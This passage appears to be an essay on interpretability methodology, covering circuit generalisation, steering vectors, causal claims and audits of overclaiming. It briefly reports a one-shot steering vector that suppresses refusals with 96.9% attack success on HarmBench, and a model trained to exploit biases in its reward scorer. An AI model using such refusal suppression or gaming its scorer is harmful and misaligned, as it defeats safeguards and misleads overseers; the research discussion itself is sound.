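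*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) built graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment from 100 prompts each. The features that best predicted a probe's output appeared in 6 to 21 times as many graphs as a random feature, while the rest of each graph varied. The paper's conclusion that the circuits share a core depends on how rare a random feature is. If a random feature appears in 1% of graphs, a feature that appears 21 times as often is still missing from 79% of them. For toxicity and sentiment, the recurring features were tied to particular words, so prompts with different vocabulary might not share them.

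*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) separates core features from variable ones by how much their activity changes when the prompt changes slightly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating factual knowledge, keeps the fact the same and varies the phrasing. It gives each feature a score for every phrasing and pools the scores with a power mean:

pooled score = (average of score^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ determines whether the result favours features that recur or features that matter a lot once. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 1. With ρ = 1/2, the recurring feature scores 1 and the other 0.25. With ρ = 2, the recurring feature still scores 1, but the other scores 2. *Circuit-Diff* reports both versions, which is better than a single average.

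However, it first discards any feature that moves up on some phrasings and down on others. This reduces noise but also removes features whose role really depends on the phrasing.

### Findings from one example that worked elsewhere

A steering vector trained on one example can work on many others. In *Investigating Generalization of One-shot LLM Steering Vectors*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) trained each vector on a single example, adjusting it until adding it to the model's activations produced the desired response. They then tested the vectors on other inputs. With a vector trained to suppress refusals, 96.9% of attacks succeeded on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

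The results on the HarmBench requests, not the training example, support a general claim about the vector's effect. They don't show that the model normally uses that direction to decide whether to refuse. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction between a way of controlling a behaviour and a variable the model itself uses. Researchers would also have to try many different training examples before concluding that one is usually enough, since some may give much better vectors than others.

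*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an earlier case, a network trained to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues ran the network on one maze with and without the cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. The walls were identical, so the two inputs matched far more closely than two bowling clips. Subtracting the resulting vector made the network largely ignore the cheese. When they tried vectors from one maze in others, a cheese vector carried over when the cheese was in a similar place. The vector therefore seems to carry information about the cheese's position and not just its presence, which tests on the original maze alone could not have shown.

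Lindsey and colleagues ran a larger check on one feature, in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. The feature represents those biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format.

The feature was active on every input, but it wasn't equally important on each. Suppressing it and related features cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. But when the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, other routes contributed more to the answer.

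### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state exactly what quantity they want to measure and which explanations their evidence leaves open. They sort evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association, such as a probe that predicts refusals from a model's activity. The next is intervention, such as a patch that changes how often the model refuses. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a single run if something had been different.

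A claim on a higher rung of the causal ladder isn't necessarily more general. A counterfactual can be true of only one prompt, while patching a thousand prompts supports a broader claim on a lower rung. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat generalisation separately, as a question of when a causal effect found in one setting also holds in another. They also distinguish finding a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour from showing that it is the only one.

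One study examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often claims go beyond their evidence. Of the claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded in a way that allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. For papers on circuit discovery, the average was 64%. The study stresses that these figures measure how readers might interpret the wording and should not be cited as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

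The percentage is uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main classifications with human oversight. When seven models classified the same claims independently, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Opus found only 41.9%. The method also counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Many of the gaps might disappear under the checklist's standard.

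Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position* (a different paper, despite the shared title), propose a rule for publication instead. A paper that uses causal language should:

1. state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association
2. name the strategy that supports the causal claim
3. list the assumptions behind it in a numbered section
4. test each core assumption, show how much the conclusion depends on it, or state what finding would count against it
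5. explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail

Lin and Liu mainly object that papers present a good score, such as high faithfulness, as if it established the cause. They audited ten papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five relied on such a score without stating the assumptions separately, and three did so to some extent. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so they don't claim that these proportions hold for the whole field.

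In a second audit, two coders classified 30 papers. They found that 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a score for the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The second audit can't show that the 30 papers lacked a dedicated section on assumptions, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and such a section would be in the main text. Lin and Liu nevertheless consider it a robust result that none of the papers had one.

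They are also too hard on the best-known circuit study, by Wang and colleagues. They write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the concern that patching might activate parallel routes. But the paper they credit with raising this concern appeared a year later, and Wang and colleagues had reported backup heads that take over when the main ones fail.

These problems weaken the audits more than the proposal. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new section with empty formulas, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could be false. The bowling study clearly makes one, that its two clips differ in no relevant way except the outcome. Listing it would have shown that the next experiment should use a placebo pair. It would also have made clear that, if the assumption fails, the study still supports an effect claim: on these two clips, copying the output of any one of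 14 blocks moved the gutter run's final activity towards the strike run's.
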